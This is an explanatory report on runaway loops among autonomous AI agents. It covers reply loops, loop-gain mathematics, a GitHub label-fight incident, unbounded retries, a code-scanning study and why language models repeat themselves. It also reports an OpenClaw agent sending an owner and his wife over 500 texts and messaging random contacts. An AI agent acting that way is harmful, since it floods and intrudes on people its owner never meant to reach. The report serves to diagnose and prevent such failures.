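# Runaway loops when autonomous AI agents act repeatedly in public channels

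## What a runaway loop is and what keeps it going

A runaway loop is a chain of automatic actions, each helping to cause the next, that continues after it has stopped serving anyone's purpose. Two accounts in one group chat can create one. Suppose a shop runs an account that answers every message with an offer of help, and a delivery firm runs another that thanks whoever writes and asks if there is anything else. A customer posts a question. The shop's account answers it, the delivery firm's account thanks the shop's account, the shop's account offers more help, and they continue after the customer has left. Either owner could test their own program alone and find nothing wrong, because the loop only appears when the two accounts interact.

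Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, a guide for developers, warns of infinite reply loops and requires that a bot's handling of other bots' messages "terminate predictably". A bot in a group normally doesn't receive other bots' messages, but once at least one of two bots has bot-to-bot communication switched on, each receives the other's direct replies to its messages. If both always use the reply function, every answer from one will therefore trigger the other.

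A bot can run on a few fixed rules, whereas an agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts that takes several actions in a row toward a goal without a person approving each one. An agent's behaviour is therefore harder to predict than a bot's, and loops can form in more ways.

### How an agent runs and what wakes it

An agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with ordinary software that carries out what the text requests. The two work in a cycle, which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in the documentation of its kit for building agents. When an event arrives, such as a user's request, the software gives the model a context containing its instructions, a description of the available tools and the history so far. If the model's output requests an action, such as running a command or sending a message, the software performs it, adds the result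 to the context and calls the model again. In Anthropic's example, the task is to fix failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then opens two files, edits one, has the tests run again and ends with a line of text reporting that they all pass. This takes four turns, or passes through the cycle.

The context carries over between turns, so whatever the model produces on one turn, including its mistakes, becomes part of its input on the next. When the context gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An instruction such as "Stop after ten replies" could disappear this way.

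A run ends when the model produces a reply that contains no action request. This termination condition, the test for whether an agent or program has finished its work, depends on the model's own output. A bound is a fixed limit on steps, time, messages or money that applies whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's kit offers two optional bounds, a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend. If neither is set, the run continues until the model produces a reply with no action request. A run can slightly exceed the spending limit because the cost of a response is known only after the software receives it.

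An exit that depends on the model's output may not stop a loop, because a stuck model may keep producing the output that continues the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which searched published agent code for loops with no limit, therefore does not count such an exit as a bound.

An agent can also start again after a run ends. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* lists three triggers for unattended runs: a schedule, a call from another program, and an event on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. Even adding a label to a proposed change can trigger a run. Nobody approves individual actions during these runs.

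Scheduled wake-ups come in two common forms, heartbeats and cron jobs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes both in OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents it studied for two weeks. A heartbeat is a periodic check-in. By default, OpenClaw prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the agent returned a set phrase, which the software kept out of the chat. An agent could also add items to its own checklist, and so give itself work for the next heartbeat. A cron job runs a given task at a given time, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

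OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the default check still runs every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, but OpenClaw has removed the filter that held back duplicate heartbeat messages, so the same update can now reach people repeatedly. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs outside the model and keeps its jobs in a database, so restarting the software does not clear them. The scheduler also stops an isolated agent run after 60 minutes unless the owner has set a different limit, but it will still start another run on schedule.

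A loop can continue past a limit that works as designed if the agents are repeatedly woken. Say an agent may take at most 20 turns per run, and every incoming message starts a new run. Two such agents can exchange thousands of messages without either going past its second turn in any run. In Anthropic's kit, if a message is still waiting when a run hits its turn limit, the software starts a new turn for it and resets the turn count, but the spending total carries over. With GitHub triggers, every event starts an independent session, so limits inside one session can't bound the whole chain, but the hourly cap on events and the daily cap on runs can. A limit has to cover the whole path that repeats, and Hou and colleagues check code for this as well as for the presence of a limit.

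### Five shapes of loop

The loops that agents get into have five basic shapes:

- An agent replies to itself when its own posts come back to it as new messages, as happened for about six minutes to an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues that treated its posts on the chat service Discord as the work of a second copy of itself.
- In ping-pong, two programs, or two parts of one program, keep answering or undoing each other.
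- Every agent in a channel answers every message, including the other agents' answers, so that each round can be larger than the one before.
- An agent retries after an error, meets the same error and retries again, which leaves the task exactly where it was.
- In escalation, each action is stronger than the last because the last one did not settle the matter.

Not all runaway loops repeat the same messages. Telegram recommends discarding repeated messages, which should work against a retry or a pair of bots with fixed replies. This does much less against escalation, where every step is new. It also wouldn't catch two language models that word each answer differently, like the pair whose Discord conversation Shapira and colleagues followed for at least nine days.

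### What a public channel adds

A public channel is any place where an agent's actions reach people or programs other than its owner: a forum, a code repository, a group chat, email or text messages. An agent can also get stuck on a private computer and waste its owner's money. In public, four more things go wrong.

An agent's output can come back to it as input. GitHub lets projects run automated scripts, called workflows, in response to events in a repository. A workflow that responds to a change by making another change could trigger itself forever, so GitHub does not start new runs for most events that a workflow causes with its built-in credential. An outside agent that acts through a person's account does not use that credential, so this safeguard does not cover it. If the agent labels proposed changes and runs whenever a label is added, it could keep triggering itself unless something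 else filters out its own labels.

Other people's programs also take part, and an agent's owner can't inspect or change them. The owner can, however, control which messages trigger the agent. In Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic has Claude read other bots' messages as background and reply to one only if it mentions @Claude. This prevents accidental loops, but another bot can still start one by including the mention in each of its replies.

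The owner pays to run the model, but a loop also sends notifications to everyone in the channel. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) points out that even a useful reply in a group may help one person and interrupt five others. Replies in a loop help nobody, and the people they interrupt usually can't switch the agent off without first finding its owner, who may be asleep.

Finally, an agent cannot always withdraw what it posts. The owner can delete a forum post, but not the email alerts that went out with it, and a text message stays on the recipient's phone. Retrying a message is therefore riskier than rerunning a calculation, which only wastes a little computing time. A duplicate message bothers someone, and if the sender misreads the second attempt as a failure too, it will send a third. After a crash, OpenClaw's scheduler gives certain interrupted jobs one fresh attempt, but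 it does not automatically repeat a job whose message may already have gone out.

### Loop gain

Whether a chain of messages fades or grows depends mostly on its loop gain, written *g*, which is the average number of new automatic messages or actions that one message or action causes.

Take a chat with five agents. One of them posts a message, and each of the four others replies to it with probability 0.2. The gain is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. On average the first message causes 0.8 replies, those replies cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, the next round brings 0.512, and so on. The average total, counting the first message, is

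1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*),

provided *g* is below 1. For *g* = 0.8 that comes to 5 messages.

If each agent replies with probability 0.3, the gain is 1.2, and the average number of replies grows from 1.2 in the first round to 1.44 in the second and 1.73 in the third. The twentieth round averages 38 messages, bringing the average total to about 225, and the expected total grows without limit as the rounds continue. The total also rises steeply as the gain approaches the threshold from below. At a reply probability of 0.24, the gain is 0.96 and the average total is already 25 messages.

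This is the mathematics of branching processes, which also describes population growth and nuclear chain reactions. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) applies it to agents that create further agents and give them authority to act, and warns that a single chain can grow much larger than the average. In the five-agent chat with a reply probability of 0.2, 41% of messages get no reply, yet the standard deviation of the total number of messages is about 9, nearly twice the average.

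Above the threshold, a chain of replies can still die out by chance. With a reply probability of 0.3, about 60% of chains do, because nobody happens to reply at some early point. A developer who tries the chat three times has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing three short conversations, and might then conclude that runaway loops won't occur.

Ping-pong between two agents that always answer each other is a special case with a gain of exactly 1, since every message causes one reply. Messages arrive at a low, steady rate that may look like normal use, and the exchange never ends. If each reply comes with probability 0.95 instead, the exchange lasts 20 messages on average, and with 0.99 it lasts 100. An alarm triggered only by a rising message rate would miss all three cases.

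The model simplifies heavily by assuming that agents reply independently and with constant probabilities. But five agents built on the same language model may well respond to the same messages. Suppose the other four all reply to a message one time in five, and otherwise none does. The gain is still 0.8 and the average total is still 5, but the standard deviation of the total doubles to about 18, so long chains become more common.

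Probabilities also change as a conversation goes on. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies the same threshold to groups of cooperating agents and adds that already active lines of discussion attract further activity, so chains that get going early are more likely to continue. The formula sets no limit on how long a chain can run, but real chains eventually stop because the number of agents, the length of the context and the capacity to communicate are all finite, and the money may run out too.

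The best evidence so far suggests that the gain is usually low in practice. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed about 223,000 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Most comments never got a direct reply, and threads were much shallower than on Reddit. This is roughly the pattern that a gain well below 1 would produce, although Eziz cautions that the site's ranking of posts or its limits on activity could also explain it. A low average across the network also doesn't rule out a runaway loop between two agents that always answer each other. The replies that did come typically arrived within seconds. At five seconds per reply, a pair would post 720 messages in an hour, probably before anyone had looked.

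### What starts a loop, what sustains it, and why nothing stops it

Gain describes how a chain continues, but not how it began or why nobody cut it off. In real incidents, these questions have separate answers.

In the chat between the shop and the delivery firm, a customer's question started the loop, but almost any other message would have done the same, so there is little to fix there. The loop continued because each program treated the other's reply as a new request. Other loops may continue because of the software around the model, for instance when a message goes out but the program records a failure. The model itself may be the cause, if repeated text in its context makes further repetition more likely, or another participant may keep prompting the agent.

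The two accounts kept replying because neither had a stopping condition that a polite reply could meet, and neither had a limit on the exchange as a whole. Adding a limit is often the quickest fix because it works even before anyone understands the cause. But it doesn't remove the cause, so if the limit resets every hour, the loop can restart each time.

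## A label fight on GitHub and 500 text messages: faults in the software around the model

Some loops that look like a language model's mistakes come from the ordinary software around it. On 15 January 2026, an automated GitHub account began repeatedly adding and removing a label on issue 16728, a bug report in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. Within a day, the report had thousands of new entries. Programmers on the forum Hacker News worked out most of what had happened, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces.

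### Two workflows and one label

Maintainers use labels to sort incoming reports, and "status/need-triage" marks a report that still needs sorting. According to one commenter, one workflow applied this label automatically, and another removed it because it wrongly treated the account that had applied it as lacking permission. The removal then triggered the first workflow again. Both workflows acted through the same account, gemini-cli, and each posted a comment explaining its change, so the account appeared to be arguing with itself, repeating the same two messages.

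Another commenter put the total at about 4,600 rounds. That number seems to come from a line on the GitHub page, "4609 remaining items", which counts the entries hidden from view. If each round left two label changes and two comments, 4,609 entries make about 1,150 rounds. Even so, the account was adding an entry at least every 19 seconds on average. Four other reports opened the same day (16723, 16725, 16732 and 16734) had the same problem. One reader of the thread calculated that ten people with notifications switched on would have received 46,000 emails from issue 16728 alone. Another replied that GitHub probably batches such emails.

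The fix appears to have been pull request 16762, a proposed change to the project's code. According to the commenter who found it, the permission check originally looked for accounts that belonged to Google's GitHub organisation, and the bot's did not. The check therefore treated the bot as unauthorised, even though it was able to change labels.

The gemini-cli account belonged to a separately registered app and didn't use GitHub's built-in credential, which would explain why GitHub's safeguard against self-triggering workflows didn't stop the loop.

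Several people in the thread were surprised that a bot could fail to recognise its own messages, since a check for them is one of the first things bot authors learn to add. One of them described how the check can still go missing. Suppose a bot passes each event to one of several "skills", and each skill is responsible for ignoring the bot's own posts. Later, someone adds a skill without this check, assuming that the central part of the program handles it. The tests pass because none of them feeds the bot's own post back in as a new event. Another commenter's first agent recognised its own name, but not the various forms its user ID could take.

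### Was it an AI failure?

Because of the name gemini-cli, some readers assumed that a language model was arguing with itself and wondered who was paying for it. Others noticed that the replies always used the same wording, which a simple script could have produced. A commenter who evidently works at GitHub explained that each organisation using the Gemini CLI agent pays for its model calls with its own key. This does not show whether the label fight involved any model calls.

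The project does use a model to sort reports. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes*, which describes a later version of the system, says that a Gemini model labels each new report by subject, type and priority. An hourly job has the model reanalyse any report that has no labels or still carries "status/need-triage". If January's system worked the same way, a label that kept coming back could have caused repeated model calls, but only about 24 a day for each report, far too few to explain thousands of entries. Fixed rules probably drove the loop, although only the logs of the workflow runs could confirm it.

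If so, a more capable model would have made no difference, and the incident shouldn't count as evidence of how language models behave. Bots on Wikipedia undid each other's edits long before language models were in use. The incident still matters to anyone who runs an agent in such a repository, because the agent reads and writes the same labels and depends on the same permission checks. Replacing one of the two workflows with an agent might have ended the fight sooner, if the model had noticed the pattern, but it might also have added a model call to every round.

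In January, each workflow's correction triggered the other, but two rules can disagree without looping, as in the current Gemini CLI rules. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled job makes the labels on each pull request match those on the linked report, removing any others. Another workflow adds a size label, such as "size/M" for 50 to 249 changed lines. Read literally, the first rule would remove that label. But the size workflow runs when someone opens, updates or reopens a pull request, not when a label changes, so the label would stay off until the next update.

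### The 500 messages

Much less is known about the other well-publicised case. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He first had it send a news digest to his inbox every morning, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported the story on 4 February, and The Star reprinted it the next day as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

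The article doesn't give a technical cause for the messages or report how long they kept coming, whether they were identical, or how Boyd stopped them. The security specialists it quotes are mostly concerned that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out could leak information to an attacker. That risk is a good reason to be careful with OpenClaw, but it doesn't explain the 500 texts. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the software was unfinished and that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read its guidelines. Boyd called the software dangerous and has since patched his own copy.

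Boyd's case may not have been a runaway loop. A single faulty command that sent a message to every entry in a long list could also have produced hundreds of texts, without any message causing the next. OpenClaw's code and documentation describe several faults that can make an agent send unwanted messages, and they would leave different traces. Nothing published links any of these faults to the case.

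One such fault is an echo, in which an agent using its owner's iMessage account can receive its own outgoing messages as if they were incoming ones. OpenClaw's developers fixed a loop of this kind on 6 March 2026, a month after the Bloomberg story. A copy of the code preserves the notes on their change along with a test file, Moltbot's *monitor-provider.echo-cache.test.ts* (2026; Moltbot is an earlier name for OpenClaw). The software keeps a record of what it has recently sent and discards an incoming message if its ID or text matches. The text record expires after about five seconds, because people sometimes send the same words twice. An echo that arrived later than that, with an ID the software couldn't match, could pass as a new message and get a reply, which could echo in turn.

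The developers tried keeping the text for 30 seconds, but went back to the short period. They also added a filter for messages containing traces of the model's internal output, and a limiter that silences a conversation after too many echoes in a short time. The limiter originally counted every message. After a review, the developers changed it to count only messages that the software had already recognised as echoes or as its own, so that it wouldn't interfere with a fast but normal chat. But this means it doesn't count an echo that gets past all the filters.

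Pairing codes could account for the messages to random contacts. By default, OpenClaw sends a short code to any unknown person who writes to the agent, on iMessage and other services. This makes sense when the account belongs to the agent alone, but on a personal account the "unknown" people are the owner's friends. Boxmining describes an agent that sent a pairing request on WhatsApp every time the writer's girlfriend messaged him while he was asleep. However, this fault sends only one message for each one received, so Boyd and his wife would have had to write hundreds of texts to receive 500, unless the codes also echoed.

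Another possibility is a backlog of old messages, which Apple's service can deliver all at once after an interruption. OpenClaw's *iMessage* calls this a "backlog bomb". The software now suppresses these backlogs and checks that it handles no message twice. An agent without that protection could treat each old message as a new request, causing a burst of replies rather than a loop. The burst would end when the old messages ran out.

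Boyd's message history would probably show which of these happened, if any did. In an echo loop, the agent replies to its own previous texts. Pairing messages are short and nearly identical, and a backlog produces answers to questions that people asked days ago. If the software had repeatedly recorded a successful delivery as a failure, the history would contain many copies of a single message.

### How an error message feeds itself

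An error message in a private log does no harm. In a chat channel, the software may handle it like any other post, and then it can wake the next agent. SynapseAI's *Multi-agent error cascade when gateway posts error messages to shared Slack channels* summarises a bug report of this kind, number 51832 in OpenClaw's issue tracker. The agents shared a Slack channel in which each accepted messages from other bots. The loop works like this:

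1. The login that the agents need in order to run expires or stops working.
2. Someone writes in the channel, which wakes agent A. The login fails before A's model has even received its instructions.
3. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agents to the chat, posts the error text in the channel under A's name.
4. The post wakes agent B. Its login fails too, and the gateway posts another error.
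5. B's error wakes A, and the cycle starts again.

The channel received more than 1,000 messages within minutes.

The loop gain is 1 with two agents and *n* − 1 with *n* agents that all respond to one another's posts, because every error wakes *n* − 1 others. Three agents would produce two errors in response to the first, then four, then eight, for a total of 1,023 messages after nine rounds. Ordinary conversation rarely reaches this maximum, because a model can decide that a message needs no answer. Here the model could not make that decision, so every wake-up ended in another post.

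This also makes written instructions useless. OpenClaw users can put rules for an agent, such as "never reply to an error message", in a file called AGENTS.md, but the login failed before the software loaded that file. The summary describes two other remedies and a drawback of each. If agents ignore all bots, they can't coordinate. If they respond only when another bot mentions them by name, the loop stops, but they no longer see one another's other messages. A third option, which the summary doesn't list, would be to send error reports privately to the owner, so that the agents could still read everything in the channel.

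SynapseAI attributes the loop to the faulty login, which did start it, and renewing the login would stop it. But any other failure the gateway reports in the channel could start the same loop again, because posted errors would still wake the other agents.

A single agent can get into the same kind of loop if its own posts come back to it. SynapseAI's *WhatsApp group echo creates infinite loop with bot mention* describes an agent whose group replies came back marked as its own. The software ignored the mark, treated the returning message as a reply to the bot, and answered it. SynapseAI recommends filtering out the agent's own messages and keeping a list of message IDs it has already answered. Either should work. It also suggests responding only to mentions, which looks weaker because the software was already counting the echo as a mention, and blocking a second response in the same group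 within five seconds. That block would stop a quick echo if the software discards messages that arrive during the five seconds, but it would only slow the loop if the software holds them and answers later.

The mention rule is also the main advice in *Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese guide to running several OpenClaw bots safely on Discord. The guide traces one runaway channel to three settings that were harmful together. After mentioning each other for a while, the bots began repeating the previous bot's answers and then mentioning other bots unprompted. When one bot mentioned everyone, all the bots started calling on each other and the channel became unusable.

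The rule works only as long as the bots' answers don't mention other bots. The guide's example suggests that they may, since the bots had picked up the habit of mentioning each other from the conversation. The settings allowed the loop to form, but the models' output helped it spread, so the fault was only partly in the software around them. OpenClaw also limits rapid exchanges between two bots, although its *Bot loop protection* notes that slower exchanges can continue.

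### Retries that cannot succeed

Many of these loops begin with the sensible idea of trying again when something fails. If each attempt at a call fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − *p*), the same formula as for a chain of replies. For *p* = 0.1, that is about 1.1, and the chance of five failures in a row is one in 100,000. A developer who tests the program will see it recover quickly every time and may not notice that the number of retries has no limit.

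At *p* = 1, the program never finishes. This happens when the failure has a lasting cause, such as an expired login, a missing file or a rule that rejects every possible answer. The same code that handles a brief network fault well will then keep retrying until something outside it stops it. With a limit of five attempts, the program would wrongly give up on only one in 100,000 tasks when the fault is brief, and it would stop after five calls when the cause is lasting.

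It is also optimistic to assume that each attempt is independent. If a model misunderstands the required format, it may well make the same mistake on the next attempt, particularly when the program sends it the same input. A program that discards the error makes this worse, because the model isn't told what went wrong. Hou and colleagues found this in a project called LiteRAG, which asks a model for a plan. If the program can't parse the plan or rejects it, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts, time or text.

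Passing the error back to the model gives it a better chance of succeeding, but it also lengthens the conversation. In an assistant published by the chip maker NVIDIA, Hou and colleagues found a loop that responds to an empty answer by adding the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. If the model keeps returning nothing usable, copies of that line accumulate and make each call longer and more expensive than the one before, though nothing else about the task has changed.

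Another service's rate limit can also cause endless retries. Slack limits how many requests a program may make in a given time. SynapseAI reports that on workspaces with thousands of users, OpenClaw hit this limit while looking up its list of permitted users, then retried endlessly. If every retry starts the lookup from the beginning, the program will reach the limit at the same point each time. Waiting longer between attempts would reduce the load on Slack, but the lookup would finish only if it could continue from where it had stopped. The workaround was to turn off direct messages.

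### Old information treated as new

A program may also repeat work because its record of what it has done is wrong or out of date. The agent may complete a task correctly and then do it again because the record still shows the task as waiting.

SynapseAI's *Agent loop does not terminate after final response* describes an OpenClaw agent that replayed a whole task after giving its final answer. Messages that arrive while an agent is busy go into a queue, and in this case the queued messages remained in the agent's context after it had answered. Restarting the software didn't help because the stored session still contained the old messages, so the user also had to delete the session files.

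SynapseAI supposes that the model caused this by producing a plausible but incorrect output. Yet the related bug reports it lists suggest that the queue was at fault. One describes the same message reaching a busy agent several times, and another describes a command for starting a new session that failed to clear the queued messages. Having to delete the stored session also fits this explanation. A better model might have detected that it had already answered, but it would have been compensating for a software fault.

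The remedy is to keep a record of finished work outside the model and check it before each action. If an agent has answered message 812, the program should mark 812 as done and refuse to answer it again, whatever the context contains. A missing count of finished orders also contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's failure in 2012, which involved no language model.

Such a record has to distinguish "not sent" from "not known to have been sent", because a text can arrive even if the connection drops before the confirmation does. In that case, it is safer to record the outcome as uncertain and ask a person, or to give each message a fixed ID so that the receiving service can discard duplicates. With a public post, the agent can also check whether the post is already in the channel before trying again.

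### Searching code for loops without a limit

These bug reports describe loops that people noticed, while Hou and colleagues analysed programs without running them to find loops that could happen. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through an agent's program keeps triggering model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, reports a path if it can repeat, each repetition does something costly or makes the stored data grow, and there is no effective limit on the repetition.

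The main example is a function in Bisheng, an open-source project, that lets a model search the web. The function calls the model and checks why the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a tool, the function adds the search request and a reply to the conversation, then calls the model again. This loop normally ends when the model eventually writes an answer instead of requesting a tool. The function has no cap on calls and no time limit, so nothing else stops it.

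The code also contains a "break" command that runs if the model requests any tool other than web search. The command ends only the inner loop, which goes through the requests, so the outer loop continues to call the model. A reader could easily believe that the command stops the whole function. When the unexpected request comes first, the function hasn't added anything to the conversation, so it sends the model exactly the same input as before.

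A limit in the wrong place can be just as misleading. If an agent is limited to ten turns, but a second program can reject its work and send it back for ten more, the process may never end unless something also limits the number of rejections.

Hou and colleagues ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects. It found 340 suspicious paths in 264 projects. A language model then filtered these down to 74 findings, and two of the researchers read the code behind each one. They confirmed 68 of the 74, a precision of 91.9%, in 47 projects. The code in the other six cases did have a limit, but in a form the scanner hadn't recognised.

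Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 failures. Another 16 involved repeated tool requests, and 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. Two frameworks (ready-made sets of parts for building agents), LangGraph and AutoGen, accounted for 45 failures. In both, a programmer can create a loop by connecting steps or agents, without writing an explicit loop, which makes it easier to overlook. The high count doesn't mean these frameworks are worse than others, since they may be more widely used. Both, like the other popular frameworks, offer ways to limit repetition, so in most of these projects the developer could have set a limit with little effort.

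### What a low count can tell us

The scan found flaws in 47 of 6,549 projects, or about 0.7%. That percentage doesn't measure how often loops occur, which depends on how often people run the flawed code and what happens when they do. If an agent handles a million conversations a month and a flaw keeps it from ending one in 100,000, that flaw causes ten loops a month.

IAL-Scan missed at least seven failures. Hou and colleagues compared it with two other searches that relied on language models, and found the seven among the places that only those searches had flagged. There may be more, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious and left out the other 6,285. Even within the 264, one of the other searches read little more than a third of the Python files, and the other ran into a time or error limit in 75 projects. IAL-Scan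 also uses a model to filter its results, so they varied between runs. In three runs on the same projects, it found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

More importantly, the scan wasn't meant to find most of the loops in the incidents above. It reads only Python, while OpenClaw is written in TypeScript and GitHub workflows are defined in configuration files. Even a version that could read all three would have trouble with the label fight, because each workflow ran briefly and finished normally, and the loop existed only between them. A loop between agents that wake each other with error messages in Slack would be hard to find for the same reason. Hou and colleagues also exclude cases where the code alone doesn't show that an agent is making no progress, such as when it keeps rewriting the same paragraph. A loop that ends at a limit of 50 steps doesn't count as infinite, though an agent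 could send 50 messages before reaching it.

The count could also overstate the problem, because the researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, not by watching programs run out of control. Some of the 68 loops may need a combination of errors that never occurs in practice. Others might hit a limit outside the code, such as a spending cap on the account that pays for the model.

Estimating how often loops happen would require records from agents in use, including the number of runs, how many ended only because they reached a limit, and how many messages those runs sent before stopping. The records would also need to link runs that trigger one another, because otherwise the label fight would appear as a long series of short, successful jobs.

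## Why language models repeat themselves

Software faults cause many loops, but a language model can also get stuck repeating itself when the code around it works properly. In August 2025, people using Google's Gemini for programming shared screenshots of the model writing "I am a disgrace" dozens of times in a row after failing to fix a bug. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called it a looping bug that the company was working to fix. The wording drew attention because it sounded like despair, but models repeat digits, list entries and lines of code in much the same way.

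### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities match the training text as closely as possible.

With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same text nearly always gets the same continuation. With sampling, it draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these stay the same at temperature 1 but become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature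 0.5. Close to temperature 0, the software almost always draws the most probable token.

Holtzman and colleagues documented in 2020 that language models tend to repeat themselves when software looks for the most probable text. In 2022, Xu and colleagues measured how each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more probable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended that measurement to eleven newer open models and up to 200 repetitions. The probability of the next repeated token rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most cases, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical probability was above 99.7% even in the least affected model. Researchers usually attribute this effect to induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it.

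This explains why a loop continues once it has begun, but not why a model writes the same sentence twice in the first place.

### Which models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The researchers generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

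The strict test avoids many false alarms. When the researchers instead looked for 10 tokens repeated 10 times, the share of one small model's responses that counted as looping rose from 30% to 84%. But nearly all the extra responses they inspected were false alarms, for instance because a calculation needed the same expression several times.

All nine models looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose worked solutions it was trained on, looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would have looped about as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

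Harder problems also caused more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest. With greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker model looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. These percentages are less precise than one would expect from 400 responses, because greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical, so each percentage depends mostly on how the model handled 20 problems.

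Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then kept repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they reached that point more often on easy problems. An agent whose run ends only when the model produces a final answer could get stuck in the same place, with its work already done.

### How a loop begins

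Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that errors in learning can cause loops. In one, the right next step is hard to learn, while a step that makes no progress, such as restating a known fact, is easy to learn.

Suppose the training text contains five equally common kinds of situation, each with a different right next step. In every situation, the right step comes next 70% of the time, and a restated fact comes next the other 30%. A model that can tell the situations apart will give the right step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding will choose that step.

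Now take a model that cannot tell them apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all five situations. Training will minimise its average error, which is

−0.3 log *q*₀ − 0.14 (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + log *q*₃ + log *q*₄ + log *q*₅),

where *q*₀ is the probability of restating a fact and *q*₁ to *q*₅ are the probabilities of the five forward steps. The factor 0.14 is 0.7/5, because each forward step is right in only a fifth of the situations. At the minimum, 0.3/*q*₀ and 0.14/*q*₁ must be equal, as must the same ratio for the other forward steps. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the restatement gets 0.3 and each forward step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact. That leaves the model in the same situation as before, so it restates the fact again.

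This is Proposition 3.1 in the paper. In general, if the easy step has probability *p* and the model can't tell *n* forward steps apart, it gives each of them probability (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, confusing three steps is enough to make greedy decoding repeat. The loop arises because the model has to divide the other 0.7 among the forward steps, even though its estimate of 0.3 for the easy step is exactly right.

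The researchers call this risk aversion, although the model isn't weighing any risk. To test it, they trained a small model from scratch on a maze-like puzzle in which a starting point leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, whereas choosing a branch at random would have reached it in 20%. With shorter branches, the model learned to choose the right one and hardly looped.

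Something similar seems to happen in real responses. On one contest problem about pairing letters into words, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated many times that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut off the response just before its final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. In five greedy attempts each, the student got stuck every time and the teacher never did. The researchers then drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful new insight. This fits the explanation well, but it is a single problem that the researchers picked out.

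A model can also loop when no step is hard, because its small errors persist. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.25 for some branches and 0.15 for others. If these errors changed randomly from one visit to the next, greedy decoding would try different branches and find the right one within ten visits about 89% of the time. But the model's most probable branch stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The model visited its most frequent branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of puzzles.

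The model's preference for certain branches comes at least partly from what it learned in training. Its second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, and the model could not have been copying an earlier choice, because greedy decoding never chose that branch. When the researchers changed the training walks to favour branches not yet visited, the model solved every puzzle with greedy decoding and never went down the same branch twice.

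### What a higher temperature changes

Many developers recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Whether this solves the problem depends on how large the learning errors are.

If each step in the example with five indistinguishable steps is one token, the easy step has a 90% chance of coming next at temperature 0.2, so the model will repeat it nine times on average before doing anything else. The chance falls to 48% at temperature 0.5 and to 30% at temperature 1. A higher temperature therefore makes the model leave the loop sooner, but at any temperature only one in five of the steps that break the repetition is the right one.

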